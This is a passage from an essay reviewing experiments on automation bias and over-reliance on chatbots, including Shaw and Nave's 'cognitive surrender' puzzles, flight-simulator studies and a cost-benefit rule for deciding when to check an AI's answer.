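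The students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. The timing fits this explanation but can't prove it. Anyone who notices a contradiction will stop to think about it, so the extra time may only show that some students noticed, not why the others didn't. The students also had other tasks, such as recording a carbon dioxide reading every minute, while a person reading a chatbot's reply usually has no other task.

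The coding experiment is closer to ordinary use of AI, since participants worked on one program at a time and had no second task competing for their attention. They still missed most of the silent errors. In the 43 tasks where the error remained, this is how far they got:

| What the programmer did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
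| Tested for a plausible fault that was not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Participants made some further check in 37 of the 43 tasks. If attention had simply drifted from the code, most of the failures should be in the first row. The largest group did something that felt like checking but was unlikely to reveal the error, such as asking the agent to review its own work. One participant explained that the tests and the required check had both passed, so "I assumed the solution was correct".

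Wandering attention could explain some of these weak checks, since thinking of a good test takes more concentration than rerunning an old one. But participants may equally have lacked the skill to think of a better test, or judged that the task wasn't worth the effort. If "attention" covers every failure to think of the right thing, the account can't be proved wrong and so isn't useful. There is good experimental evidence for a narrower version, in which people who monitor a usually reliable tool while doing other work let their attention drift to that work. This version explains much less about a person who reads one answer with nothing else to do.

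This view also can't explain everyone who follows wrong advice in a control room. The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggested that some people skip part of the evidence and others look at it without taking it in, but some see that it contradicts the aid and follow the aid anyway.

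## Second view: a ready answer takes the place of thinking

People sometimes accept a wrong answer from a tool even when they have time, are paying attention and could find the right one. According to the second view, they do so because they already have an answer. People usually stop looking for something once they have found it, and a tool can produce an answer before they have started to look.

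Suppose the tenant asks the chatbot about her notice period on a free evening, with the lease next to her laptop. The reply is clear and addresses exactly what she asked, so the question feels settled and she starts writing her letter. The second view predicts that she often won't open the lease even when she has time, whereas she would be much more likely to open it if busyness were the whole problem.

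The idea goes back to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who wrote about automation bias in 1996. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes their formal definition, which describes the tool's cues as a "heuristic replacement" for careful searching. Heuristics are mental shortcuts, and most work well enough. In this case, people treat the computer's message as if they had already searched for themselves.

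### Wrong instructions beside accurate gauges

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the NASA experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights on a computer. They steered with a joystick, reported when they passed certain points on a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and indicated which button to press.

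The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students who had only the instruments missed 0.18 of them (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

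According to Skitka's report *Automation*, they estimated on average that 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Someone who believes that nearly one instruction in five is wrong, and has a perfectly accurate gauge on the same screen, has good reason to glance at the gauge.

In an interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) and in the published paper, Skitka suggested several reasons why people didn't check the automated output. One was "cognitive laziness", since most people prefer whatever takes the least mental effort. People also slack off when they share a task, and may do the same when they share it with a computer. Or they may treat the computer as an authority that knows better than they do.

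Three follow-up studies in *Automation* count against the last explanation. Skitka asked 200 students to imagine an emergency in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. In one scenario, the computer reported a fire in the first engine while the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students learned how reliable each source was and then chose which engine to shut down. On average they showed no preference for the computer, and most followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had acted on the computer's message without looking for other evidence, rather than weighing the gauges and dismissing them.

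That is close to what the second view claims, but it doesn't rule out the first. The students in the simulator were steering the whole time, so their attention may have been on the joystick. Skitka herself traced both kinds of error to reduced vigilance, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also argues that automation bias depends partly on attention. The imagined emergencies also made the comparison unusually easy, because the students read both messages and both reliability figures on the page.

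*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* provides better evidence for separating the two views. In this study, 120 medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system that sometimes gave false warnings. They accepted the false warnings 65.8% of the time in simple cases, 53.5% in simple cases with interruptions and 51.7% in complex cases. Students accepted fewer false warnings when interrupted, although they should have accepted more if divided attention were the main cause.

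Doctors make similar mistakes in practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had wrongly labelled as showing an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and one patient in ten received unnecessary drugs.

Expert pilots have also acted on a single message against their own principles. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the cockpit's alert system falsely indicated an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, though they later said in a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

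In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and Heers reported that pilots explaining their decisions after a simulated flight were likely to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not appeared. If an answer can change what people believe they saw, they may sincerely report a check that never happened. This is another reason to be careful with surveys about checking.

### Fluency as a sign of truth

The tenant would probably check her lease if the reply were full of spelling mistakes or contradicted itself. Psychologists have found that people are more inclined to believe a statement when it is easy to take in, and they call this ease processing fluency. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) applies this finding to text from language models.

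Trusting text because it is easy to read can be reasonable when ease goes together with knowledge of the subject, as it long did in professional writing. Writing a clear page about tenancy law took effort, and most people who could do it knew some tenancy law. A language model writes equally clear prose whether or not the content is correct, so clarity is now weak evidence of accuracy, but readers still respond to it.

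In an experiment with 81 people, *Beyond "Made with AI"* found that those who saw no label or other signal did not distinguish fluent false text from true text. They gave the false text an average rating of 6.28 and the true text 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance. This does not show that fluency misled them, because there may have been nothing in the texts to give the errors away. Testing the effect of fluency would require comparing the same false claims in clumsy and polished prose.

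### Shaw and Nave's third system

Shaw and Nave have developed the second view into a general theory. They start from the distinction between quick intuition (System 1) and slow, effortful reasoning (System 2), which Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Someone who hears "two plus two" thinks of four at once, but has to work to multiply 1,347 by 12. People generally avoid that work unless they have a reason to do it, such as a reward or a suspicion that their first answer is wrong.

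They add a third system, System 3, which is reasoning that happens in an AI instead of the person's head. It seems as analytical as System 2 but takes the user about as little effort as System 1. The user may never feel the suspicion that normally starts slow reasoning, because the AI's answer already looks like the product of slow reasoning.

Shaw and Nave distinguish between cognitive offloading and cognitive surrender in how people use System 3. A person who offloads hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole. For example, a shopkeeper who adds up the day's takings on a calculator still knows roughly what the total should be and would notice an extra zero. A person who surrenders does little or no reasoning before asking and doesn't evaluate the answer. Shaw and Nave also consider surrender broader than automation bias, because they take automation bias to concern particular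 errors and surrender to be a general disposition to depend on the machine.

### Seven puzzles and an unreliable chatbot

Their experiments used puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. For example, a lamp and a bulb cost £22 together, and the lamp costs £20 more than the bulb. Most people immediately think the bulb costs £2, but then the lamp would cost £22 and the pair £24. The bulb actually costs £1. Shaw pointed out in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026) that anyone who takes a moment to check the obvious answer can see that it is wrong.

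In Study 1, 359 people each tried seven of these puzzles in a university laboratory. Shaw and Nave had 121 of them work alone and gave the other 238 access to ChatGPT, which they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious but wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation.

People with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles it got right and 31.5% of those it got wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Their confidence averaged 77.0%, 11.7 points higher than that of people working alone, and it did not fall significantly among those whose chatbot had been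 wrong more often.

The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% matters more than the 79.8%, because many people who followed a wrong answer would have given the same one without help. Out of every 100 puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, people consulted it on about 53. If they were as good at puzzles as everyone else, they would have solved about 24 of those 53 alone. With the wrong advice they solved about 14 fewer, so by this rough estimate the chatbot misled them on 60% of the puzzles they could have solved. That share is lower than 79.8% but still large, and it would be higher if weaker solvers consulted the chatbot more, which seems likely.

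Study 2 tested whether people adopt the AI's answer because they are in a hurry. About half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had as long as they liked. When participants consulted the AI and its answer was wrong, those with the deadline followed it 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those without one. Shaw and Nave had expected the deadline to increase reliance.

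The deadline mainly hurt people's own reasoning. Accuracy on a puzzle without AI fell from 46.9% to 32.6%, and hurried people who rejected a wrong answer were more likely to replace it with another wrong one. By contrast, hurried participants who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles on which it was right. People with plenty of time accepted wrong answers about as readily as people with almost none, which is hard to explain if lack of time or attention is the main cause.

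### Did they stop thinking?

Across their three experiments, Shaw and Nave looked at cases where someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. In 73.2% of these, the person followed the wrong answer, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. In 19.7%, the person rejected the answer and solved the puzzle, which they counted as offloading. In the other 7.1%, the person rejected the answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

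These labels describe how much people thought, but the experiments recorded what people answered, and answers alone can't show that. Someone might work on the lamp puzzle for a minute, arrive at £2, then ask the chatbot and get the same answer. She would count as having surrendered, although she had thought about the puzzle and sought a second opinion. Another person would count as having offloaded even if she solved the puzzle first, opened the chat out of curiosity and ignored the reply.

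The rise in confidence is better evidence that people aren't only saving effort. A person who knowingly skips a check to save time should remain a little unsure of the answer. Shaw and Nave argue that people instead treat fluent, confident output as authoritative, which weakens the doubt that normally makes them think harder. Since the chatbot was right about half the time, people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, about five points more than people working alone. Their confidence rose about twice as much as their accuracy. But they had no feedback and didn't know how often the chatbot was wrong. If they expected it to be right nine times in ten, as they might from ordinary use, more confidence was reasonable.

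### Fewer people say "I don't know"

If a ready answer can suppress doubt, people who are given one should be less willing to admit that they don't know something. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

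The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would be likely to make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost every question wrong. The table shows how often people declined to answer when no money depended on being right.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI answers on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% |
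| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% |
| 3: as 1b, repeated with new participants | 32% | 2% |
| 4: AI answers appear without a request | 35% | 1% |

The fourth experiment most resembles a search engine that puts an AI summary above its results. Its participants had not chosen to ask the AI, so a general eagerness to use AI can't explain why they stopped saying "I don't know".

People with AI gave more answers but got fewer right, 9.2% compared with 27.5% without it. Their average confidence was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that some people must have given up answers they knew or could have remembered, so the AI did more than fill gaps in their knowledge. Someone who has seen *Bend It Like Beckham* might recall the shirts if she tried for a few seconds, but an answer on the screen gives her less reason to try.

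Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that, because the advice was nearly always wrong, following it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. That seems too strong. Whether a choice is sensible depends on what the person knew, and nobody had told the participants that the AI was unreliable on these questions. The conditions shown in the table had no penalty for a wrong guess, so it made more sense to give any answer with some chance of being right than to give none. Even someone who faintly remembered the shirts might reasonably have trusted a confident reply over their own memory. Small payments for accuracy, with a penalty for errors, closed only a little of the gap, which suggests that the lack of a penalty isn't the whole explanation.

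The researchers do not settle on an explanation. People may trust the AI, having an answer available may make it feel easier to commit to one, or fluency may suppress the doubt that would otherwise make them pause. Only the third explanation clearly fits the second view.

### A friendly tone

If the form of an answer can stop people looking further, a friendlier chatbot might stop them more often. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne tested this in *The Decision to Verify* (2026). They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions each and showed them a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. Some people saw answers in a neutral style, while others saw the same information with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further.

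Participants could search the web with a button below the chatbot or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. After each question, they had to say which option the chatbot had chosen. People who failed more than half of these tests were excluded, so inattention is unlikely to explain why participants accepted wrong answers.

People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. But whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their own traits, such as their trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer. Some participants checked whatever the chatbot told them and others never checked. The warm tone therefore seems to have made wrong answers more acceptable without doing much to stop people looking for other sources. Yazan and colleagues describe the tone's influence as subconscious, but they measured whether people agreed with the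 chatbot, not whether they noticed its tone affecting them.

People differed a lot in whether they searched after reading the same answer. This is a problem for a simple version of the second view, in which a polished answer ends the search by itself. The difference in tone was also fairly small, since participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one. A colder chatbot might have sent more of them to other sources.

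People who consulted another AI source were more accurate, but ordinary web searches did not predict accuracy. One reason may be that the researchers chose questions with confusing search results and used the most common misleading result as the chatbot's wrong answer.

Warm answers can also be easier to read, which makes it hard to separate the effect of tone from that of fluency. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and whether it tailored its answers to the user's context, and found that warmth and tailoring each made the text easier to read. The effect of warmth on persuasion depended on whether the answers were tailored. This held after adjusting for length and readability, so ease of reading can't fully explain it.

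### How far the view reaches

The chatbot experiments made the AI wrong far more often than people would normally expect. It was wrong on half the questions in the studies by Shaw and Nave and by Yazan and colleagues, and on nearly all of them in the studies by Marcoccia and colleagues. Yet Marcoccia and colleagues found that several leading models often answered most of the film questions correctly. Because wrong answers are rarer in ordinary use, the resulting drop in accuracy is weak evidence of harm there. In the flight simulator study, by contrast, the aid gave correct instructions 94% of the time, and the students still followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

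The tasks were also puzzles and trivia, and people may take more care over a lease than over the price of a bulb in a puzzle. But the puzzles were unusually easy to check. Checking the answer to the lamp puzzle takes one addition, while checking a chatbot's summary of a long contract takes an afternoon, so people who don't check the puzzle seem unlikely to check the summary.

A ready answer seems to make thinking less likely, but it doesn't prevent it. In Study 1, people rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers they asked for and only 7.3% of the right ones, so at least some of them were evaluating what they read. The gap was less clear in Study 2. People without a deadline rejected 25.4% of wrong answers and 19.7% of right ones, while people with a deadline rejected slightly more of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Across the three experiments, people surrendered less often if they enjoyed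 effortful thinking or scored higher on a short intelligence test, and more often if they trusted AI more.

Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because an AI may be better at the task. Wharton Executive Education (2026), which summarises their work for managers, makes the same point about structured, well-defined tasks. Their results support this. In Study 1, correct chatbot answers raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 14. On those figures, people benefit from the chatbot as long as it is right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, they would solve about 67% of the puzzles, compared with 46% alone.

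That calculation depends on people knowing roughly how good the tool is at the task. In the interview with The Capitol Forum, Shaw worried that they may not. Someone who delegates programming to an AI and gets good results may begin to ask it about her mental health, where its accuracy could be very different, and slip from offloading into surrender without noticing. This is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it, because each participant used the chatbot in a single session on one kind of puzzle.

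## Third view: skipping the check is often reasonable

A person who accepts a wrong answer without checking it may still have made a sensible choice. Suppose a supermarket buys apples by the crate and never weighs them. It will sometimes pay for apples it didn't get, but if weighing every crate would cost more than the missing apples, the manager is right to skip it. According to the third view, much of what researchers count as over-reliance is reasonable in the same way, because checking takes time, most answers are right, and many of the wrong ones do little harm.

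Some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed said checking would defeat the purpose of using AI. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein worries about how little people check, but accepts that skipping the check is often efficient because verifying an answer can easily take longer than generating it.

### How often an ideal operator would look

The argument is older than chatbots. In 2000, Moray and Inagaki objected to experiments that had found operators complacent because they missed failures. They argued that a missed failure alone does not show complacency, and that researchers must work out how often an operator should look before they can call her complacent.

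Even an ideal operator misses some failures, because she can't look at everything at once. Suppose a warning light stays on for ten seconds, and she has so many other instruments to read that the best she can do is glance at it every 30 seconds. If warnings begin at random moments, she will catch only a third of them. A colleague who glances at the light once a minute is looking too rarely, but he will still catch one warning in six, and he may catch one that she would have missed.

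Moray and Inagaki therefore wanted to judge operators by how they divide their attention rather than by what they detect. *Complacency*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, similarly says that a missed signal doesn't prove an operator was complacent. It says detection depends on how clearly the signal stands out and how much evidence the operator wants before acting, not on how often the operator looks. The claim about detection goes a little too far, since nobody can notice a brief warning light without looking at it in time. The entry also warns that the best rate of looking is very hard to define.

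Calling a skipped check "complacent" affects who gets the blame. Moray and Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, wrote that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". If a designer gives an operator more displays than anyone could watch, the operator will miss things however hard she tries.

This objection applies to the 1993 flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, which counted the failures people detected. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing standard for such experiments. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated. The way with the lowest penalty is the ideal, and researchers can measure how far people depart from it.

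When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to existing data, they found that people whose automation was consistently and highly reliable monitored it in a more "expensive" way, but became more efficient over time. People who are growing complacent should get worse at monitoring as their trust grows, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not fit the data.

This only partly supports the third view. People who move towards the ideal seem to be learning the task rather than becoming careless, but these people still monitored inefficiently overall. Under the model, the best strategy is also the same however reliable the automation is. If so, an operator can't justify looking less often because the automation rarely fails, which is how people usually defend skipping a check. That result may depend on the simulation and the downsides the model includes, and it might not hold for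 someone deciding whether to check a single answer.

### A rule for a single answer

For a single answer, the bargain can be written as a rule: check when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check would find the error, L is the loss if the error goes uncorrected, and c is the time or money spent on the check. The left side is the average loss the check prevents. L and c must be in the same unit, and minutes work well for most office tasks.

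Suppose an office worker asks a chatbot to draft an email about moving a meeting. The draft has a 5% chance of containing an error, which would take ten minutes to sort out if she missed it. A careful check takes three minutes and would catch 80% of errors. Checking would therefore save her an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4 minutes, less than the three minutes it takes, so she should skip it.

Now suppose a lawyer asks the same chatbot for a case to cite in court. The chance of an error is still 5%, looking up the case would reveal 95% of errors, and a false citation would cause 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, of extra work and trouble. The check saves 0.05 × 0.95 × 3,000 = 142.5 minutes on average and takes ten minutes, so she should check. The chatbot is equally accurate in both examples, so its accuracy alone doesn't determine whether to check.

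The answer changes again if most of the loss falls on other people. If the lawyer bears only 5% of it, the check saves her about 7.1 minutes but still takes ten. She is better off skipping it, although her client and the court need her to do it.

By this rule, it isn't reasonable for the tenant with the lease to skip the check. If she leaves too early and owes another month's rent, she might have to work 40 hours to earn it. If the chatbot is again wrong 5% of the time and checking catches 95% of its errors, reading the clause saves her 114 minutes on average and takes perhaps two. Skipping the check would make sense only if the chatbot were wrong less than once in about 1,100 such questions.

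People can also choose a quicker check. A ten-second glance at the date and time in the email might find half of the errors. That would save an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 minutes, or 15 seconds, which is more than the glance takes. The office worker should therefore glance at the email, even though she shouldn't read it carefully. The lawyer could start with a one-minute search to see whether the case exists. If this found 70% of errors, it would save 105 minutes on average. Spending the other nine minutes would raise the share found to 95% and save another 37.5 minutes, so she should do the full check.

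### What happens as tools improve

A check becomes less valuable as errors become rarer. The table shows how many minutes each check would save on average at different error rates, with everything else unchanged.

| Chance of an error | Email (check takes 3 minutes) | Citation, lawyer bears the whole loss (10 minutes) | Citation, lawyer bears 5% of the loss (10 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 570 | 28.5 |
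| 5% | 0.4 | 142.5 | 7.1 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 28.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

Reading the email carefully is never worthwhile in this range. It would be worthwhile only if more than 37.5% of such emails contained an error. For a lawyer who bears the whole loss, checking citations is worthwhile if more than about 0.35% of them, or one in 285, are wrong. If she bears 5% of the loss, the threshold rises to about 7%.

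At an error rate of 0.1%, checking 1,000 citations would take 10,000 minutes and save about 2,850. The lawyer would be right to stop checking, even though her rate of over-reliance would then be 100%. So someone can have a high rate of over-reliance and still be behaving reasonably, especially with a very accurate tool.

Errors may also become harder to find as they become rarer, because developers are likely to fix the obvious ones first. Suppose the error rate falls to 1%, the check now finds only 30% of errors, and each missed error still loses 3,000 minutes. The check then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.3 × 3,000 = 9 minutes but takes ten, so it is no longer worthwhile. Errors that are hard to find therefore weaken the case for an ordinary check, even when they are just as harmful.

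The economics paper *Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) models people who can process only limited information and must choose which situations to plan for. In the model, they are unprepared for a situation if it is unlikely, if the best response to it has little to do with the best response in normal times, and if each person benefits more from an action when others take it too. By this reasoning, people caught off guard by a rare failure may have divided their attention sensibly beforehand.

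The rule works with averages, though, and some people can't risk even one serious error. A large law firm can absorb one false citation in 1,000. A lawyer who would lose her licence over one might reasonably spend more time on checks than they save on average, for the same reason that people insure their houses.

### Do people respond to these costs?

Even if the rule is sound, people may not behave as it recommends. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people respond to how much effort checking takes and how much they gain from it. They argued that people choose whether to engage with a task or accept the AI's answer, depending on the effort each option takes. Some researchers had instead treated over-reliance as an inevitable result of how people think.

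In five online studies, 731 people were shown mazes with four possible exits and had to identify the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Participants first practised with feedback, so they saw the AI make mistakes, and then worked without feedback.

The researchers varied how much effort it took to solve the maze by using grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. They varied how much effort it took to check the AI by changing what came with its suggestion. Some people saw only the suggested exit, some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and others got the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could find the mistake.

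| What changed | What happened to over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of easy, with no path shown | Rose |
| Highlighted path added to an easy maze | No clear change |
| Highlighted path added to a medium maze | No clear change |
| Highlighted path added to a hard maze | Fell |
| Written directions instead of a highlighted path, medium and hard mazes | Rose |
| Bonus for each correct hard maze raised from 1 cent to 50 cents | Fell |

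Most of this fits the third view. People can solve a small maze almost at once, so a highlighted path saves them little work. Solving a large maze takes much longer, but tracing a highlighted path through it is still fairly easy. Written directions save less work because a person has to match every word to a square on the grid. In these studies, written directions reduced over-reliance no more than showing no path did.

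Vasconcelos and colleagues think this may be why explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments. In one, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI's explanation listed the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list took about as much effort as estimating the meal from scratch, so people had little reason to check it.

The result for medium mazes fits their theory less well, because they had predicted that the highlighted path would help there. They suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough. That may be right, but the theory becomes difficult to test if researchers can decide how hard is hard enough only after seeing the results.

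Another study made the AI's mistakes obvious by colouring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to 0%, though only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong suggestions each. This is weak evidence for the third view because the blue line reveals the mistake to anyone who looks at the maze, so people don't have to decide whether a check is worth the effort. An account based on limited attention predicts the same result, and it could also explain part of the benefit of the ordinary highlighted path.

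The bonuses are better evidence because they changed the value of a correct answer without changing the maze or the path. The rule gives a rough estimate of how much checking they justified. In this study the AI was wrong on four of the 16 mazes, so even a perfect check was worth at most a quarter of a cent on average with the low bonus and 12.5 cents with the high one. Participants in the other studies earned about 20 cents a minute. At that rate, the low bonus justified at most 0.75 seconds of checking and the high bonus at most 37.5 seconds.

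Nobody can check a 50 × 50 maze in 0.75 seconds, so participants who cared only about money should have accepted every suggestion when the bonus was one cent. In the studies without a bonus, participants had no financial reason to check, yet some still caught the AI's mistakes. Some said they enjoyed the mazes, and others may have wanted to do the job properly. The value of a correct answer clearly includes more than money. Recognising this makes the third view more realistic but harder to disprove, because almost any behaviour looks reasonable if one can assume enough hidden enjoyment or effort.

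One way around this problem is to measure how much people value an easier check. In the last study, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits with both the suggestion and an explanation. The researchers adjusted the smaller payment until each person found the two options about equally attractive. On medium mazes, people would give up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions, a difference worth roughly two cents. They would also give up about 17 more for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on an easy one.

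People were therefore willing to pay to save effort. They would pay more for the highlighted path on medium mazes, where it had not clearly reduced over-reliance in the first study, so they may have valued it for letting them finish sooner rather than for helping them catch mistakes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people make a strategic decision to over-rely. "Strategic" may be too strong a word, since in their own framework people can make these trade-offs without being aware of it. More importantly, the results show that people check more when checking is easier or more rewarding, but not that they check the right amount. Someone who checks one answer in 50 when errors do little harm and one in 20 when errors are ruinous is responding to the stakes but still checking far too little. The maze task was also low-stakes, so it can't show how a doctor or a lawyer would weigh the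 same choice.

The explanations in these experiments were also better than the ones most people get from a chatbot. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path contained a visible mistake. But a chatbot that misreads a lease can still give a clear explanation and cite a plausible clause number.

### What users don't know

To use the rule well, people need a fair idea of how often the tool is wrong and how much harm an error would do, and they usually know neither. Suppose the lawyer checks 100 citations and finds them all correct. She might conclude that the chatbot hardly ever invents a case, but if 3% of its citations were false, she would still have about a 5% chance of seeing 100 correct ones in a row. She could stop checking if the error rate were below 0.35%, but to be 95% confident of that, she would need about 850 correct citations in a row.

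She would also have to check all 850 citations. If she accepted them without looking them up, she would know only that nobody had complained yet.

Experience can mislead people even when mistakes are dramatic. Gruber, in *Decision making in avalanche terrain*, describes a slope where a skier has a one-in-20 chance of setting off an avalanche. That is far above the accepted level of risk, but on average someone can ski it 19 times without incident. After ten descents, about 60% of skiers would have set off no avalanche. They would not know how close they had come, and anyone watching might begin to doubt the safety rules.

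Railway workers near Doncaster in England made a similar mistake in 2015. According to Aerossurance, they had walked back along the track without incident while trains were still running. They assumed it would be fine to do it again after lunch, but this time they had a near miss. People may learn nothing from a silent error because it is less obvious than a near miss.

Aerossurance also describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist, to drop the label "complacency" and ask instead whether the person saw the risk and, if so, how much risk she was willing to accept. The third view is a good defence of someone who saw the risk and accepted it for a sensible reason, but a much weaker defence of someone who never saw it. An observer can't easily tell which case it is, because neither person checks.

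The rule as written also leaves out what a person learns from a check. Looking up one citation may not be worth ten minutes for that citation alone, but the lawyer also learns something about how reliable the next thousand are likely to be. It can therefore make sense to check a few answers at random, even when no single check would be worth the time on its own. A person who never checks has no good way to tell whether the time she saves is worth the errors she misses.

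Stein argues that many people use AI in areas where they have no idea what a good answer looks like and can't tell when something has gone wrong. For the rule, this means their chance of finding an error is close to zero. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for tax advice that has a 20% chance of being wrong, she would lose 3,000 minutes to an error, and she would find only one error in 100. A ten-minute check would prevent an average loss of only six minutes, so she should skip it. But she would still lose an average of 600 minutes by relying on the advice. Unless the chatbot saves her more time than that, she should ask an accountant. The rule leaves out this option because it only compares checking an answer with accepting it.

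### When other people bear the loss

The third view is weakest when the person who skips the check doesn't suffer the consequences of a mistake. In 2025, the Australian branch of the consulting firm Deloitte produced a report for the federal government on a computer system used to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after the government published the report. Deloitte produced a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

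Looking up even 150 references at five minutes each would take 12.5 hours, which is very little for a contract of that size. Checking was clearly worthwhile if everyone's losses are counted, but Deloitte bore only some of them, through the refund and the bad publicity. Rudge spent his own time finding the errors, officials had to deal with a faulty report, and the public had paid for it. The employee who prepared the references may have expected to lose even less than the firm did.

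It isn't clear from the case whether anyone at Deloitte weighed these trade-offs and decided to skip the check, since each person may have assumed that a colleague had done it. But the case shows how easily skipping a check can create work for several other people. If an author skips a ten-minute check and 20 readers each have to do it, they spend 200 minutes to save the author ten.

An employer, a client or a court can change this by making the author bear more of the loss. A small increase may be enough. In the court citation example, the lawyer would have reason to check if she bore just over 7% of the loss instead of 5%. But this works only if she knows roughly how often the chatbot is wrong. If she believed that it invented one citation in 500, when it actually invented one in 20, she would expect the ten-minute check to save her only 5.7 minutes even if she bore the entire loss, so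 she would still skip it.

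## Fourth view: people misjudge what the tool needs from them

Someone who sensibly weighs the value of checking will still decide badly if she misunderstands the tool. According to the fourth view, many people use a language model as they would a calculator or a search engine. They make one request and expect one correct result, so they see no reason to check the result or refine the request.

Accepting the first answer without checking or refining it works well with a calculator. Typing 17 × 23 specifies the problem completely, and the only right answer is 391. A request to a language model usually leaves a lot out, many replies could be acceptable, and even a perfectly clear request can get a false answer. Some users don't see the difference. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), a study of people who asked language models for help with software, one participant said,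 "I think it works same as a search engine."

According to this view, people overestimate how often the tool is right, which would explain why they don't check its output. They also underestimate how much they need to tell it, which would explain why they don't refine the output. The evidence for these two claims is different.

### The belief that machines are nearly perfect

*The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) compared how much people rely on machines and on other people. Nearly 275 students took part in one of three experiments that involved detecting something in a picture. The students said they favoured automated aids over human ones, but during the task they were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one, and they tended to rely on themselves.

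To explain the mismatch, the researchers suggested that people have a "perfect automation" schema, a prior expectation that machines hardly ever fail. On this account, people admire machines in general but judge each one harshly, because a mistake they would forgive in a colleague makes a machine look broken.

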